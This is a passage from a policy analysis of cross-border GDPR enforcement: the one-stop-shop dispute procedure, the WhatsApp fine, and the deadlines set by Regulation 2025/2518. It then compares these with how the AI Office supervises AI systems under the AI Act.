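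Suppose someone in Latvia complains about such a company. The Irish authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities whose residents are affected. They have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection". If the Irish authority revises the draft in response, the others have two more weeks to object. If it rejects the objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit. The Board normally has a month to decide by a two-thirds majority, or two months in a complex case. Its decision binds the Irish authority, which then issues the final decision.

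Disputes between data protection authorities can change the result considerably. The Irish authority began investigating WhatsApp's privacy information in December 2018 and circulated a draft decision two years later, proposing a fine of €30 million to €50 million. Eight authorities objected. In July 2021 the European Data Protection Board instructed Ireland to reassess and increase the fine, and in September Ireland set it at €225 million. The Board took about two months to resolve the dispute, so most of the delay came earlier.

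Such disputes have become rare. Mondaq reports that the Board issued no binding decisions in 2024 or 2025, although the number of one-stop-shop procedures rose from 982 to 1,299. According to EDPB figures, 572 of the 2025 procedures led to final decisions. The authorities may now agree more easily, or they may accept weaker drafts to avoid a dispute. Disputes also cannot arise in cases that never reach a draft.

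Delay is the most common criticism. According to ComplexDiscovery's *EU agrees on GDPR cross border enforcement reform*, the Irish authority completed 79 percent of the cross-border complaints it led between May 2018 and September 2023, but some complex investigations took several years. The article attributes the delays to translation, limited resources and differences between national procedures. A completion rate can also make an authority look more effective than it is, because it counts one person's dispute over a deleted account the same as an investigation of a service with hundreds of millions of users.

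### What the new procedural regulation changes

Regulation (EU) 2025/2518 adds common procedures and deadlines. It has been in force since 1 January 2026, but Matheson's *New era for cross border GDPR enforcement* notes that it covers only cases opened or complaints lodged after 2 April 2027.

An authority that receives a cross-border complaint will have six weeks to send it to the presumed lead authority, and the Board can settle disagreements about which authority leads (Arthur Cox's *Cross border processing complaints*). The lead authority will have 15 months to complete its investigation, plus up to 12 more if the case is complex, according to CADE Project's *EU adopts new procedural rules to streamline cross-border GDPR enforcement*. Simpler cases must end within 12 months. If the company has already fixed the problem and the complainant does not object, the authorities can close the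 case early.

The other authorities will also learn more before they see a draft. The lead authority must send them an early summary of the key issues, and the European Parliament's *Further specifying procedural rules* describes a shared electronic file they can use to prepare objections.

These deadlines are still long. If someone in Latvia lodged a complex complaint in mid-April 2027, the draft decision might not arrive until late August 2029, and the period for objections would still follow. IAPP's *EU lawmakers announce deal on cross border GDPR enforcement procedures* reports that the privacy group noyb had indicated it might challenge the regulation.

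### How the AI Office differs from a lead authority

Like the one-stop shop in data protection, the AI Act gives an AI laboratory's own chatbot a single supervisor, and other authorities must bring their suspicions to it. Those authorities have much less influence over the result than under the one-stop shop.

| | GDPR cross-border case | AI system that the AI Office supervises | AI system that national authorities supervise |
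|---|---|---|---|
| Who investigates | Lead national authority | AI Office | Authority of a state where the system is on sale |
| Can other authorities object? | Yes, to the draft decision | No, but they receive notice before a ban or recall | Yes, within three months of a national restriction |
| Who settles the dispute | Data Protection Board | No procedure | Commission |
| Time limit for the investigation | 15 months, or 27 if complex, for new cases from April 2027 | None | None |

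In the WhatsApp case, the delay came after the investigation had opened, so a deadline for deciding whether to act, like the AI Office's four months, would have helped little. Legislators took more than seven years to add deadlines for GDPR investigations themselves.

The AI Act also has no equivalent of the GDPR's emergency procedure, which lets a data protection authority other than the lead impose measures in its own country for up to three months in urgent cases. If a laboratory's own chatbot were harming people in France, the French government could tell public hospitals to stop using it, much as it changed its vaccination advice for Ixchiq. But no French market surveillance authority could use the AI Act to stop the laboratory from offering it to everyone else. A similar temporary power would let national authorities act in such cases while keeping central supervision in place.

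The case for letting national authorities object to the AI Office's decisions is weaker. Under the GDPR, Ireland's authority decides about services that people use throughout Europe, while Ireland funds the authority and benefits from the companies' presence. Objections let other countries correct for this conflict of interest. The Data Protection Board cannot take over an investigation when the lead authority is slow, whereas the AI Office investigates companies itself and acts for the whole EU. Central supervision therefore removes the home country's conflict of interest but not the bottleneck, because authorities that once waited for Ireland's authority may instead wait for a small unit in Brussels. This supports Ireland's request to study the Digital Services Act's record before centralising further.

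Under the AI Act, Latvia can restrict the hiring tool in its own market first, and other countries can object afterwards. This can protect job applicants sooner than the GDPR's process, in which a draft decision has to circulate among the authorities. However, without a lead authority, Spain and Sweden may investigate the same tool at the same time. They could choose a lead state, as in medicines safety, where one country monitors a substance for the others but does not gain exclusive power over the companies that sell it.

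A laboratory's chatbot can also fall under both laws. The AI Office may supervise it under the AI Act while the Irish authority leads a privacy case about the same conversations. The EDPB (2026) is working with the Commission, including the AI Office, on guidelines about how the two laws interact.
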